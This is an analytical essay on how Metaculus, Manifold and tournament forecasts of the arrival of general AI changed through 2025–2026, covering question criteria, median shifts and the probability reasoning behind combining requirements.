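The obvious explanation for the spring decline is that AI agents had become useful. Wiblin dates the change of mood to December 2025 in *What the hell happened with AGI timelines in 2026?*, when tens of thousands of programmers found they could leave Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 to work on large projects unsupervised. In July 2026 Wiblin listed further reasons for expecting AGI sooner, including the rapid growth of AI companies' revenue and Anthropic's report that AI was speeding up its research. Wiblin also withdrew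 part of the previous argument because a new analysis had found that AI agents completed tasks for about 3% of what a person would cost, and that this share was not rising as the tasks got longer.

The news of early 2026 made Wiblin's own estimate about a year earlier. The Metaculus median on 20 June was only nine months earlier than at its peak, and it had moved eight months later while the excitement was still growing. The forecast may have reacted slowly, or forecasters may have decided that better coding agents were weak evidence about the model car and two-hour conversation requirements. The comments don't show which, because the question had 650 on both 26 February and 20 March, though the median moved eight months between those dates.

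The largest change came after June. A Metaculus listing of questions showed a median of 8 November 2030. The stored copy of the listing dates from 26 October 2026, but its numbers may be older. The question had 654 comments on 20 June, 670 in the listing and 686 on 6 December, so if people commented at a steady rate, the numbers date from mid-September. The listing also showed a 25% chance that the easier question's event would happen by 23 September 2026. That day had passed by late October, which also suggests that the numbers are older than the copy.

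The model car is the requirement that AI seems furthest from meeting, and robots improved sharply in the autumn, with many of the best results coming in November. Those November results can explain only the last seven months of the median's fall, from November 2030 to April 2030, because the listing already showed 27 of the 34 months by which it fell between June and December.

Progress in mathematics is more likely to have influenced the earlier part, at least if the listing dates from September or October. In September 2026 OpenAI published an AI system's solution to the Millennium Prize problem on the Navier–Stokes equations. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, compared this with a December 2024 survey of more than 1,000 AI researchers, whose median date for such a result was about 2054. Todd had forecast that AI would score 97% in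 2030 on FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, and it had reached 94% by September 2026.

None of the four requirements involves research mathematics, so a proof about fluids is relevant only if fast progress in one area is a sign of fast progress in others, and the experience of 2025 is a reason to doubt that. However, Todd found that superforecasters, AI experts and the general public had all underestimated recent progress. This consistent error gives forecasters some reason to move other AI forecasts earlier.

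The median date forecast in December 2026 was only 11 days later than the one forecast in February 2025, but it was roughly three or four years earlier than the February 2025 forecast would have implied once updated for the time that had passed. In February 2025 the combined forecast gave a 25% chance of general AI by 10 October 2026, and that day passed without a qualifying system. Ruling out the earlier dates leaves 75% of the probability, so the updated median would be the date by which the old forecast gave a 62.5% chance (25 + 75/2). That date was between April 2030 and April 2038, and probably around 2033 or 2034.

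### The "key factors" on the question's page

Metaculus lists "key factors" beside the forecast. These are suggestions that users vote on, not the forecasters' own explanation, and many are labelled with directions that make little sense. In the copy from 26 February 2026 on Longterm Wiki, the factor with the most votes, 83, was a Chinese war with Taiwan, which was labelled as making general AI arrive earlier. A war would threaten the supply of advanced chips, so a delay seems much more likely. Strong regulation of AI companies (50 votes) and a loss of funding (14 votes) had the same label.

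The labels were just as odd in December. Metaculus labelled a loss of funding as something that "hastens" general AI, and multi-year contracts for computing power and AI learning to handle unfamiliar situations as things that delay it. So many labels were reversed that the wording of the vote may be to blame. A user who means that a war makes general AI less likely may choose "decrease", which the site could then treat as an earlier date. Some votes are also not serious. On Anthony's easier question, for example, an AI becoming a student at an arts university in Vienna had 22 votes.

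The direction given for one factor in the December list does make sense. The factor is a 10 November 2026 blog post from the AI Futures Project, the group behind *AI 2027*, whose title says that an intelligence explosion will probably come in 2027 after all. At least one user evidently thought it relevant, but neither the list nor the votes show how many people changed their forecasts because of it.

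### How the range changed

The quartile range covered about 11.5 years in February 2025, 16.7 years in October 2025, 12.2 years in June 2026 and 8.5 years in the listing from later that year. A range of dates normally shrinks as an event comes closer, so the narrowing after October 2025 may not mean that forecasters became more certain. It helps to measure how far away the dates were on the day of each forecast. The last row below assumes that the listing is from mid-September.

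| Date of forecast | Years until 25% | Years until 50% | Years until 75% |
|---|---|---|---|
| About December 2024 | 2.6 | 7.0 | 18.3 |
| 22 February 2025 | 1.6 | 5.1 | 13.2 |
| 30 October 2025 | 3.0 | 7.6 | 19.6 |
| 20 June 2026 | 2.7 | 6.7 | 15.0 |
| About mid-September 2026 | 1.5 | 4.2 | 10.1 |

The longest wait in each row is between five and nine times the shortest. Nearly two years of rapid progress had shortened the forecast wait but done little to settle how long it would be. In September 2026 the combined forecast still gave a 25% chance of general AI within about 18 months and a 25% chance that it would take more than ten years.

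Between February 2025 and the later listing, the lower quartile moved 17 months later and the upper quartile moved about 18 months earlier. Some of the change in the lower quartile was inevitable, because its old date was October 2026 and no qualifying system had appeared. That does not explain the change in the upper quartile, which is therefore better evidence that forecasters had come to doubt very long delays.

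The combined forecast gave a 2.7% probability to dates after 2199 in December 2024, and 1.7% in February 2025. Forecasters who choose such dates may expect a catastrophe or a permanent ban on advanced AI, or may just think that nobody will bother to build the model car. The forecast does not show which of these reasons they had.

### What a moving median can show

The median can change even if no forecaster changes their mind. Suppose five forecasters' best guesses are 2028, 2030, 2033, 2040 and 2060, so the median is 2033. If two more people join and choose 2027 and 2029, the median becomes 2030. The effect can be stronger on Metaculus because newcomers' forecasts are recent, and Metaculus gives recent forecasts more weight. With about 1,900 forecasters in 2026, the square-root rule implies that about 44 new forecasts could move the headline date substantially.

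The weighting favors recent forecasts because many people make one forecast and never return. Someone who in 2023 gave a 20% chance of general AI by the end of 2025, and has not returned since, still has a fifth of their probability on dates that have passed. Without the weighting, such forecasts would keep the median too early as time passed without general AI, and would make it slow to respond to news. The drawback is that a few dozen active users may largely determine a median that appears to represent 1,900.

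Forecasters have little to gain from getting this question right. Metaculus rewards accuracy with points and reputation, but the question may stay open until 2080, and users can improve their standing sooner by forecasting elections. AI Impacts, a research project on the future of AI, points out that prediction markets cannot reward a correct forecast of an event that prevents the payout, and that many people believe human-level AI could lead to human extinction. Metaculus isn't a market, but its points would also be useless if humans went extinct. People probably answer the question because they care about it, so the group is unusually interested in AI.

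The strongest argument for trusting Metaculus is its record on other questions. Open Philanthropy, a grant-making foundation, published a check of Metaculus's forecasts from a tournament on AI progress. If forecasts are well calibrated, a quarter of outcomes should fall below the lower quartile, a quarter above the upper one, and likewise for every other part of the range. Across all questions, the forecasts did not depart significantly from this pattern in a statistical test, although the results differed by type of question. This is encouraging for forecasts about the near future, but it is much weaker evidence about the forecast date for general AI, which has ranged from 2030 to 2057.

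No similar check is possible for AGI forecasts themselves. In *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, a report for the research organization RAND, Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026) describe the lack of resolved forecasts as a basic weakness of the field. They are somewhat reassured that expert surveys, crowd forecasts and models based on computing power have all moved toward earlier dates. This agreement is some evidence, but the methods are not fully independent, because the people behind them read the same news and often one another's forecasts. They also note that different wordings of the same survey question can shift answers by 10 to 15 years, several times as much as the Metaculus median moved during 2025.

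The site's forecasts are not fully consistent with one another. In March 2023 Christopher King, a commenter under Leong's post, compared the general AI question with one about the time between the first weakly general AI and the first superintelligent AI, for which the forecast was 42.6 months. General AI should come no later than superintelligence, so the gap between weakly general and general AI should be no longer than that, but the forecast gap was several years longer.

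The conflict remained in the Metaculus listing of 2026, where the two medians were 38 months apart but superintelligence was expected after 28.1 months. Only 357 people had answered the superintelligence question, compared with about 1,900 for the general AI question, so different groups of forecasters may account for some of the difference. Subtracting one median from another also gives only an approximate interval. Many people who forecast superintelligence may not have assumed that the system would first have to assemble a model Ferrari.

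## Why the date falls years after the easier question's

Forecasters expect the weakly general AI question to be met sooner because it requires a shorter conversation and doesn't require a robot to assemble a model car. In a Metaculus listing from the autumn of 2026, its community median was 3 September 2027, compared with 8 November 2030 for the general AI question. This gap of 3.2 years was about half the gap in October 2025. Forecasts for the separate requirements suggest that the longer conversation accounted for less than a third of the earlier gap. Most of the rest probably came from the model car and the need for one system to do everything.

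### The two sets of requirements

*When will the first weakly general AI system be devised, tested* (Anthony, 2020) requires a single unified system to do four tasks. The general AI question also requires a single unified system.

The system must pass the kind of Turing test required for the silver medal of the Loebner Prize, a contest for chatbots. *On the Loebner Silver Prize (a Turing test)* describes the 2018 finals, in which four judges questioned four bots and four humans over four rounds. In each round, each judge had 25 minutes to exchange text messages with one bot and one human. A bot that fooled half the judges would have won silver. The contest ended after 2019, so someone would have to organize an equivalent.

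The system must also score 90% on Winograd schemas, which test whether a reader can tell what a pronoun refers to. An example is "The jug would not fit in the cupboard because it was too wide." "It" is the jug, but if "wide" becomes "narrow", "it" is the cupboard. The system must also reach the 75th percentile on the mathematics section of the SAT, the American college admission test, working from images of the exam pages. The remaining task is to learn Montezuma's Revenge, an old Atari game in which the player must make a long sequence of correct moves before earning any points.

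| | Weakly general AI question | General AI question |
|---|---|---|
| Conversation | text chat of the Loebner Silver type | two hours, with text, images and audio files |
| Language and knowledge | 90% on Winograd schemas | mean of 90% on an exam in 57 subjects |
| Problem solving | 75th percentile in SAT mathematics | 90% of interview-level coding problems |
| Acting in an environment | explore all 24 rooms of Montezuma's Revenge | assemble a 1:8 model Ferrari |
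| Limits on training | fewer than ten SAT exams; under 100 hours of play | none |

The easier question is stricter in one respect, because it requires a system's training data to include fewer than ten SAT exams. Developers train current models on much of the public internet, which probably contains far more than that. A laboratory could build a system that assembles the model Ferrari and passes the two-hour conversation, yet have trouble showing that it met the SAT rule. The wording therefore doesn't guarantee that the easier question's event will come first.

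The conversation is probably the hardest of Anthony's four tasks because, according to *On the Loebner Silver Prize (a Turing test)*, it is the only adversarial one, so judges who find a weak point can keep questioning the machine about it. Metaculus's administrators have also read the silver standard as requiring reasonably well-informed judges, which makes it harder than the short tests with ordinary judges that AI systems have already passed. When the post appeared, forecasters gave a 25% chance that a system would meet all the easier requirements by July 2024. The post said it was hard to imagine how that could happen, and no system met them by then.

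### How the gap has changed

The gap was once much wider. In February 2021, the median for the easier question was 2036, according to Astral Codex Ten's *Metaculus Monday 2/8/21* (2021). The general AI median was probably in the early 2050s, which would put the gap at more than 15 years. By the spring of 2023, the easier question's median was January 2026, according to The Decoder, five years and nine months before the general AI median of October 2031.

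The table shows dates on which both medians are known. When Metaculus gave only a month, the calculation uses the first day of that month.

| Date of forecasts | Weakly general AI | General AI | Gap in years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 13 October 2025 | 15 August 2027 | October 2033 | 6.1 |
| 30 October 2025 | 17 October 2027 | June 2033 | 5.6 |
| Probably November 2025 | 19 November 2027 | August 2033 | 5.7 |
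| 26 February 2026 | 20 February 2028 | April 2033 | 5.1 |
| 20 June 2026 | 23 June 2028 | February 2033 | 4.6 |
| About mid-September 2026 | 3 September 2027 | 8 November 2030 | 3.2 |

The last row gives the latest matching pair. By 6 December 2026, Metaculus showed 15 April 2030 for general AI. If the easier question's median had stayed where it was, the gap would have been 2.6 years, but that median may well have moved too.

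Small changes in the gap between the two questions' dates mean little. In September 2025 the Metaculus median for the easier question was 16 April 2027, and by the end of October the median was six months later. The gap also shrank by half a year between 13 and 30 October without any obvious cause.

The gap was not always wide before October 2025. In the winter of 2024–25, the easier question's median was 11 December 2026, according to Metaculus. The gap was about 5.1 years if that median is from December and 3.3 years if it is from late February, because the general AI median dropped sharply that winter.

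### Why the gap is not a waiting time

It is tempting to conclude that forecasters in autumn 2026 expected general AI to arrive 3.2 years after weakly general AI. That does not follow, because the difference between two medians can be very different from the median difference. Suppose that five futures are equally likely:

| Future | Weakly general AI | General AI | Wait in years |
|---|---|---|---|
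| A | 2027 | 2028 | 1 |
| B | 2028 | 2029 | 1 |
| C | 2029 | 2035 | 6 |
| D | 2031 | 2036 | 5 |
| E | 2036 | 2037 | 1 |

The median dates, 2029 and 2035, are six years apart, but the median wait is one year, because the wait is one year in three of the five futures. Subtracting the average dates does give the average wait, which is 2.8 years here.

Metaculus has asked directly about a different waiting time. Its *How many years after the silver Turing Test is passed will an* (2020) asks how long AGI will take to follow, and 41 forecasters gave a median of 1.3 years. The question opened in May 2020, three months before Barnett's, so "AGI" may originally have meant Anthony's weaker kind. In that case, the median estimates the time between passing the conversation test and completing the rest of the easier question's tasks.

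A forecast of the time from weakly general AI to superintelligence is more useful, because it shows how a direct estimate changed as the gap narrowed. It fell 14%, from 32.8 months on 30 October 2025 to 28.1 months in the autumn 2026 listing, while the gap between the two medians fell by more than 40%. Far fewer people answered the superintelligence question, but their answers are a reason not to conclude from the narrower gap that the expected wait has collapsed.

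### Meeting every requirement at once

The general AI question needs all four abilities in one system, so its date cannot be earlier than the date of the last requirement to be met. If T₁ to T₄ are the dates on which AI first meets each requirement, and T is the date of the first system that meets them all, then

T ≥ max(T₁, T₂, T₃, T₄)

For any date t, it follows that

P(T ≤ t) ≤ the smallest of P(T₁ ≤ t), …, P(T₄ ≤ t)

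In other words, the chance of general AI by 2030 can be no higher than the chance of the least likely requirement by 2030.

The chance of meeting both requirements by a given date can be much lower than the chance of meeting either one. Imagine 100 equally likely futures. A machine passes the two-hour conversation by 2030 in 50 of them, and a robot builds the car by 2030 in 50. If the two achievements are independent, the robot also succeeds in half of the 50 futures where the machine passes, so both happen in 25 of the 100, or 25%.

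If the achievements depend on each other completely, both happen in the same 50 futures, and the chance of getting both by 2030 is 50%. This could be the case if both abilities depended on the same breakthrough in how models understand pictures. At the other extreme, laboratories might have money for only one of the two projects, and the chance of getting both would be close to zero.

The effect is small when only one requirement is in doubt. If the car has a 50% chance and the exam a 99% chance, the chance of both is between 49% and 50%, however the two are related. Adding easy requirements therefore hardly changes the date, but adding another hard one can delay it by years.

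### Forecasts for the separate requirements

The subject exam requirement is no longer in doubt. isinlor's separate question about it resolved with a date in June 2025. Metaculus has questions similar to the other three requirements, but none matches exactly, and most of the latest known forecasts on them are a year old.

| Event | Latest known median | Quartile range | Forecasters | Date of forecast |
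|---|---|---|---|---|
| Long, informed, adversarial Turing test | 10 May 2029 | November 2026 to October 2033 | 175 | October 2025 |
| Over 80% of competition-level coding problems | 26 May 2027 | September 2025 to February 2030 | 141 | late 2025 |
| Machines match kindergartners at building with LEGO | 30 March 2027 | April 2025 to January 2030 | 219 | 2025 |
| Robots on sale can build a personal computer | 13 August 2030 | unknown | 19 | June 2026 |

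The long Turing test is the closest match. Its judges and human participants must be experts on AI, which Barnett's general AI question does not require, but it can be entirely in text, without pictures. The expert judges probably add more difficulty than the lack of pictures removes, so the forecast date for this test may be somewhat late as an estimate for the real requirement.

Barnett (2020), in *Before 2030, will an AI complete the Turing Test in the Kurzweil/Kapor*, asked for the probability that a computer would win Kurzweil his bet with Kapor, and 525 forecasters gave 85%. That test also involves hours of conversation with each judge. The forecast for the long test, which appeared on the site at the same time, implies only about 54% for the same deadline.

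The expert judges could explain part of this difference, but the two groups of forecasters also differ. Manifold traders were much less confident than Metaculus users about the bet. Manifold's *Which AI model will first pass the Longbets version of the Turing* lists a 52% chance that AI will pass by the end of 2029. The bet also has an administrative obstacle because, according to Manifold's *Will Ray Kurzweil win his 2029 Turing Test bet with Mitchell Kapor?*, only a test arranged by the Long Now Foundation counts.

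Metaculus' *When will an AI be able to solve over 80% of competition-level* (2021) covers harder coding problems than the general AI question does. Its pass mark is lower, but a system that solved four in five competition problems should solve nearly all sound interview problems. AI should therefore meet the general AI question's coding requirement before the date in this forecast, and current systems probably have the ability already. The median forecast was still in 2027 after an AI system had solved every problem at the 2025 world finals of university programming. Forecasters may have been allowing for the time until somebody ran the right test and published the result.

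LEGO is a poor substitute for the model car because the standard set by a kindergartner is low and the bricks need no glue, screws or wet decals. The LEGO forecast also shows how slowly some users update. In December 2024, Metaculus' *When will there be machine-kindergartner parity in LEGO construction?* had a median of 18 September 2026 and a lower quartile of 15 June 2024. The combined forecast put at least a quarter of its probability on dates that had already passed, although the question was still open.

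Manifold's *When will a humanoid robot be able to unbox a 5,000+ piece* is closer to the real task, though it had only four traders. The robot must read the manual of a newly released LEGO set and build the whole model in one continuous attempt. The traders give a 45% chance that this happens by the end of 2028 and 57% by the end of 2029, so the median is in 2029. The site displays a later expected date, June 2034, because a few very late possibilities raise the average.

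Building a computer involves screws, cables and connectors, like building the model Ferrari, but far fewer parts, which pushes the date earlier. Metaculus' *When will commercially available robots be able to build a personal computer* requires robots that people can buy, which pushes the date later, whereas one laboratory prototype would be enough for the model car. Metaculus users listed the need to handle several components at once with millimetre-scale precision as a cause of delay, and standardized components as a reason for an earlier date. The Ferrari also requires this precision, but its parts are much less standardized.

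Conditions about sale and safety can add many years. Metaculus' *When will there be a robot available for sale to the general* (2024) had a median of July 2041 for a robot that reliably and safely changes diapers. In November 2025, the median for a general household robot was April 2032. General AI doesn't require either robot, so its median can be earlier than both without contradiction.

### Whether the forecasts fit together

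Throughout 2025, the median date for general AI was later than the median date for the long Turing test, as it should be. Comparing the two questions' probabilities for the same date is a stricter test of whether the forecasts are consistent.

Forecasters gave a 50% chance that robots able to build a computer would be on sale by 13 August 2030. Drawing a straight line between the quartiles of the long Turing test forecast gives about a 57% chance that the test will be passed by then. If the two events were independent, the chance of both by that date would be 0.50 × 0.57, or about 29%. If they were as positively correlated as possible, it would be 50%. The general AI forecast, as it stood on 20 June 2026, implied about a 34% chance by August 2030, which is close to the figure for independence.

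The later forecasts fit less well. The autumn listing implied about 48%, almost the maximum. In December the general AI median was in April 2030, so the chance by August was above 50%, more than the computer-building forecast would allow if it were a true component. Forecasters may have become more optimistic about robots since June, or they may think a laboratory can build the car before anyone can buy a robot that assembles computers. Both explanations are plausible, and only 19 people made the computer forecast, so the mismatch is not strong evidence of an error.

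The Turing test forecasts allow another check, which does not depend on independence. If passing the conversation is necessary for general AI, then

P(everything else is met | conversation is passed) = P(general AI) / P(conversation is passed)

In February 2025, the forecasts implied about a 48% chance of general AI by the end of 2029 and a 55% chance that an AI would pass a long Turing test by then. Dividing the first figure by the second implies an 87% chance that, if an AI passed the test by the end of 2029, one system would also meet all the other requirements by then, including assembling a model car. By late October, the two chances were about 32% and 54%, and the implied chance of meeting the other requirements had fallen to 59%.

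The 87% figure is hard to defend, because robots were still bad at precise work at the time. Some forecasters may have believed that an AI capable of deceiving experts for two hours would soon solve robotics as well. Others may not have thought about the car. Also, 1,499 people forecast general AI and only 171 forecast the Turing test, so possibly no one held both views.

### What accounts for the gap

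On the October 2025 figures, the harder conversation requirement explains less than half of the gap. The median date was 15 August 2027 for the easier question and 10 May 2029 for the long Turing test, 1.7 years later. The median for general AI was another 4.4 years after that. If the general AI question's actual conversation requirement is easier than the expert version, it explains even less of the gap.

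The conversation requirement explains the changes during 2025 even less well. Between February and October, the median date for the long Turing test moved only three months later, while the median for general AI moved three and a half years later.

People may have expected the model car to take longer than the conversation, which would explain the remaining 4.4 years after the Turing test and fits the state of robotics at the time. But the combination of requirements could produce nearly the same delay even if nobody thought the car was harder.

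Suppose the model car requirement had the same forecast as the long Turing test, so that each had a 50% chance of being met by May 2029 and a 75% chance by October 2033. If the two were independent, the chance of meeting both would reach 50% when each had a chance of √0.5, or about 71%. Linear interpolation between those dates puts this around the start of 2033, less than a year before the actual general AI median. If forecasters instead expected both to be met at the same time, the combined median would stay in May 2029.

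So a median of 2033 shows that forecasters had serious doubts about a requirement other than the conversation, though it does not prove that they expected robots to lag far behind. That requirement was probably the car, because AI had already met the exam requirement and was close on coding. Combining the requirements could add years only because the car was uncertain. Without the car, the conversation would have been the only hard requirement left, and the general AI median should have been much closer to 2029.

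The remaining possibility is that many people forecast their own idea of general AI instead of the four tests. The two questions' titles differ mainly by the word "weakly", which is enough to make a casual reader choose a later date for general AI. In 2021, Astral Codex Ten described the easier requirements as less demanding than full human-level intelligence, but still a sign of impressive general intelligence. Someone who sees the easier question this way may answer the other by estimating when AI will be fully human-level, without considering practical details such as how a robot would handle a 3 mm screw.

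The 87% figure from February 2025 fits this explanation. But experienced Metaculus users usually read the rules, and the forecasts from late 2025 look reasonable as answers to the actual question. Asking the same forecasters for two dates, one with the car requirement and one without it, would measure the effect. Without such a comparison, we can only guess how much of the gap comes from people using their own definitions.

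### Why the gap narrowed in 2026

The gap between the two questions' medians narrowed between 13 October 2025 and 20 June 2026. The easier question's median moved ten months later, from August 2027 to June 2028, while the general AI median moved eight months earlier. Optimism about difficult tasks therefore explains only part of the narrowing.

The passage of time can explain why the easier question's median moved later. In October 2025, Metaculus showed a 25% chance of weakly general AI by 12 March 2026, and that date passed without a qualifying system. Ruling out the early dates should have moved the median later by more than ten months, so forecasters probably also saw news that made them expect a system sooner. The general AI forecast put much less probability on the first half of 2026, so less of it was ruled out as those months passed.

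Between June and the autumn listing, the easier question's median moved almost ten months earlier and the general AI question's moved 27 months earlier. Forecasters may have changed their minds about robots in particular, but the general AI median would also have moved further if they had only decided that AI in general was progressing faster.

In June the median waits were about 2.0 years for weakly general AI and 6.7 years for general AI. If forecasters concluded that everything would happen 1.5 times as fast, the waits would become 1.3 and 4.5 years. That would put the medians in October 2027 and December 2030, close to the September 2027 and November 2030 that Metaculus showed. A general speed-up takes more years off a long wait than off a short one, so the gap between the dates shrinks even when no requirement has become easier relative to the others.

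Forecasters had reason to raise their expectations of AI progress in general, because most of them had recently underestimated it in several areas. Company leaders were the main exception among the groups Todd compared, and they had been only slightly too optimistic.

There was also good news about robots, some of it early enough to matter. In late 2025, forecasters gave a 45% to 50% chance that a general-purpose robot able to learn from video would be on sale for under $20,000 before 2030. By July 2026, the forecast for Metaculus' *Before 2030, will a commercially available, general-purpose robot capable of learning new* was 74%. Several of the users' reasons concerned cheap manufacturing, which is irrelevant to a well-funded laboratory. Others, such as progress in learning from video, would also help a robot assemble the model Ferrari.

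Forecasters may also have started to expect the requirements to be met closer together. A commenter under *On the Loebner Silver Prize (a Turing test)* argued that people should think less about the contest and more about AI taking over AI software research, because that would soon lead to the other abilities. If this is right, the car and conversation requirements depend on the same event, and requiring both adds little delay. This would explain why the later general AI forecasts were so close to the maximum that the component forecasts allow. But those component forecasts were months old by then, and newer ones could show that people had only become more optimistic about each requirement separately.

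## Similar questions put to other forecasters

The Forecasting Research Institute, which studies forecasting methods, ran the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament from June to October 2022. In October, a group of forecasters in the tournament with excellent records gave a median date of 2060 for a system much like the one in the general AI question, except that it did not have to assemble a model car. On the same date, the Metaculus median for the full set of requirements was 2040.

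### How the tournament worked

The 169 participants were 80 superforecasters and 89 experts. The superforecasters had done well in earlier tournaments, mostly on questions about politics and economics that resolved within a year or two. The experts worked on AI, climate change, nuclear weapons or biological risks.

Ezra Karger, the institute's research director, described four stages of forecasting to Rodriguez and Harris (2024) in *Ezra Karger on what superforecasters and experts think about existential risks*. Participants first made forecasts alone. They then joined teams made up only of superforecasters or only of experts, and revised their forecasts. In the third stage, the organizers merged these teams so the two groups had to argue with each other. Finally, each team saw the other teams' forecasts and could revise again. Participants explained their forecasts in writing at every stage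 and produced more than five million words.

All participants had to answer the questions about existential risks, but the organizers assigned the shorter-term questions at random. This is probably the main reason only about a third of participants gave a date for "advanced AI".

That question asked when the first unified AI system to meet four criteria would be trained, tested and publicly known. Three of the criteria also appear in the general AI question: a two-hour adversarial Turing test, high competency at answering questions across diverse fields, and high competency on the interview-level problems in APPS. The fourth, which replaced the model car requirement, was to learn Montezuma's Revenge, the Atari game from Metaculus's easier question, in at most 100 hours of play.

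Participants gave the dates by which they saw a 5%, 50% and 95% chance of such a system. The table shows each group's median answers, from *What do XPT forecasts tell us about AI timelines?*

| Group | People | 5% chance by | 50% chance by | 95% chance by |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Superforecasters | 32–34 | 2035 | 2060 | 2120 |
| All experts | 23–24 | 2029 | 2046 | 2097 |
| AI experts only | 9 | 2029 | 2046 | 2100 |

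The nine AI experts are also in the row for all experts, so the matching medians are not two independent results.

Discussion brought the superforecasters' median dates closer together, reducing their standard deviation by 38%. Among the AI experts the standard deviation rose by 35%, but there were only nine of them, so one or two changes of mind could account for the rise. *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* (Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) reported that neither side materially changed the other's views on the tournament's existential-threat questions in four months.

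### The teams' reasons

The teams disagreed mainly about how much weight to give recent progress. Participants who chose early dates pointed to the latest language models. One team thought that if the improvement from GPT-2 to GPT-3 continued with GPT-4, a machine might pass the Turing test within a decade. Some relied on the "scaling hypothesis", the idea that larger models and more computing power are enough to reach general AI without a theoretical breakthrough. DeepMind's Gato had also shown that one network could do very different tasks.

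Participants who chose late dates pointed out that people had made optimistic predictions about AI for about 75 years, and that earlier methods had improved quickly before reaching their limits. One team argued that nobody can tell during a rapid period of improvement when growth will start to slow. Another argument was based on driverless cars, where the first 90% of the problem took about 10% of the work.

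Several teams thought it would be harder for AI to meet all the criteria together than to meet any one alone. One team expected AI to meet the exam and coding criteria first, which has turned out to be a good forecast. Two teams raised the familiar worry that developers might not bother to combine the four abilities in one system, or to show that it could play Montezuma's Revenge.

Some of the very late dates had little to do with the difficulty of AI. One team said its latest forecasts meant "never", because it put the chance of human extinction over a long enough period above 5%. Another said general AI might change the world so radically that nobody could run the tests. These arguments affect the 95% dates much more than the medians.

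One team compared its question with the general AI question, which it said had a median forecast of 2043. The team recognized that its own question was easier, so Metaculus users would presumably give it an earlier date. But it thought those users underestimated how hard it would be for one system to learn several tasks. So at least this team gave a later date because it disagreed with Metaculus users, not because it misunderstood the criteria.

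### Who was asked

Metaculus's own forecasts roughly show how much the choice of forecasters mattered. On 31 October 2022, when the tournament closed, the median forecasts were 2028 for the easier question and 2040 for the general AI question. The organizers judged the tournament's criteria to be harder than the first question's and easier than the second's. If Metaculus users agreed, their median forecast for the tournament's system would have fallen between 2028 and 2040.

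The superforecasters' date was therefore 20 to 32 years later than Metaculus users would probably have given for the same system. That gap is larger than the 12 years between the forecast dates for the two Metaculus questions, which differ in all four tasks. So for the superforecasters, who answered mattered more than any one requirement. The comparison is unclear for the experts, whose date was 6 to 18 years later than Metaculus users would probably have given.

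These groups are small, however, and neither is a random sample. About 500 people applied to take part as experts, many through the organizers' professional networks, and Karger called the result a convenience sample. Readers commenting on Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”* cite a dropout rate of 51% for experts and 19% for superforecasters. They also quote the full report's finding that 42% of the experts, but only 9% of the superforecasters, had attended a meetup of the effective altruism movement, which takes a strong interest in risks from AI. People who attend these meetups tend to expect advanced AI early, so a broader group of experts might have given a later date than 2046. Metaculus attracts people with similar interests, which may partly explain why its forecast differs from the superforecasters'.

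The participants' knowledge of AI was also limited. Astral Codex Ten's *The Extinction Tournament* quotes Peter McCluskey, a superforecaster in the tournament, who did not notice anyone with substantial expertise in machine learning. Many of the other superforecasters suspected that recent progress was hype, and McCluskey could not get them to look closely enough to see why it might not be. The participants had 59 questions to discuss, so nobody could spend long on this one. Metaculus users don't have to study AI either, but they choose their questions, while the tournament assigned this one to people who might never have thought about it.

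Metaculus rewards forecasters with points, whereas the institute set money aside to pay for accurate short-term forecasts in 2024 and 2030. Making people wait until 2060 for a bonus was impractical, so for dates after 2030 the institute used "reciprocal scoring". Participants gave their own forecast and also predicted what the other superforecasters and experts would say, and they scored well if those predictions were accurate. Hadshar, who wrote up the results with the institute, describes the method as new and not fully proven.

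Karger and others had tested this method on 1,500 members of the public, in three groups of 500. The first group had no reward for accuracy, the second had a reward based on what happened, and the third had to predict superforecasters' answers. The second and third groups did about equally well, and both beat the first. But the questions in that experiment resolved soon. In the tournament, superforecasters were better than experts at predicting superforecasters' answers, and Hadshar suggests this may be because they are a small community whose members often discuss forecasts. A high score may therefore show familiarity with other superforecasters more than insight into the 2060s.

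The tournament closed a month before OpenAI released ChatGPT. Metaculus users could revise their forecasts afterwards, but the tournament's medians were fixed, so comparing them with a 2026 Metaculus forecast as though they were current would be misleading.

### How the tournament's other AI forecasts turned out

Some of the tournament's shorter-term questions have since resolved. Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* covers 38 of the 172, including four about AI progress. For each one, the table gives the probability each group assigned to what happened.

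| Question | Superforecasters | Experts |
|---|---|---|
| Best score on MATH, a set of difficult mathematics problems | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Best score on MMLU, the exam in 57 subjects | 7.2% | 25.0% |
| Best score on QuALITY, a test of reading long texts | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-medal performance at the International Mathematical Olympiad in 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% |

Both groups underestimated AI, and the superforecasters underestimated it more. The four results are not independent, because they all reflect the same improvement in language models. They are still evidence against the 2060 date, especially the result on MMLU, which the general AI question also uses. But a participant who expected the conversation requirement to take until 2060 could have been badly wrong about MMLU without needing to change the date much.

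The experts were more accurate than the superforecasters on AI, but the two groups had almost the same accuracy across all the resolved questions. On green technology, where progress was slow, the experts were further off. Hydrogen made with renewable electricity cost $7.50 per kilogram in 2024, while the superforecasters' median forecast had been $4.50 and the experts' $3.50. The experts may have done better on AI only because they expected technology in general to advance quickly. On average, individual participants in both groups were no more accurate than a simple rule that extended the current trend.

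According to a passage of the institute's report that McCluskey quotes, the groups hardly differed in their forecasts of how well AI would do on MATH, MMLU and QuALITY by 2030. Yet their median dates for advanced AI were 14 years apart, so different expectations about test scores don't explain the disagreement either. McCluskey thought that much of it was about whether rising scores are a sign of general intelligence or only of better preparation for narrow tasks. Better scores alone might therefore not have changed the superforecasters' minds.

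The institute plans to revisit the advanced AI question in 2030. As of December 2026, the Metaculus median for general AI was April 2030. If a qualifying system appeared in April 2030, it would come five years before the date by which the typical superforecaster gave a 5% chance of one, but just inside the experts' range.

### Manifold's copy of the question

In April 2026, Manifold's *When will the first general AI system be devised* had an "expected" date of 2036.38, or about May 2036, while the Metaculus median was June 2032. Manifold's traders may have been more doubtful about AI, but the difference could also come from how the two sites summarize forecasts.

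Manifold's page does not define "expected". The word normally means a probability-weighted average, which very late dates raise more than they raise a median. Suppose someone gives general AI a 60% chance of arriving in 2030, a 30% chance of 2036 and a 10% chance of 2090. The median is 2030, because more than half of the probability is on that year. The average is

0.6 × 2030 + 0.3 × 2036 + 0.1 × 2090 = 2037.8

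If the person moves the last 10% from 2090 to 2060, the average falls by three years and the median stays the same.

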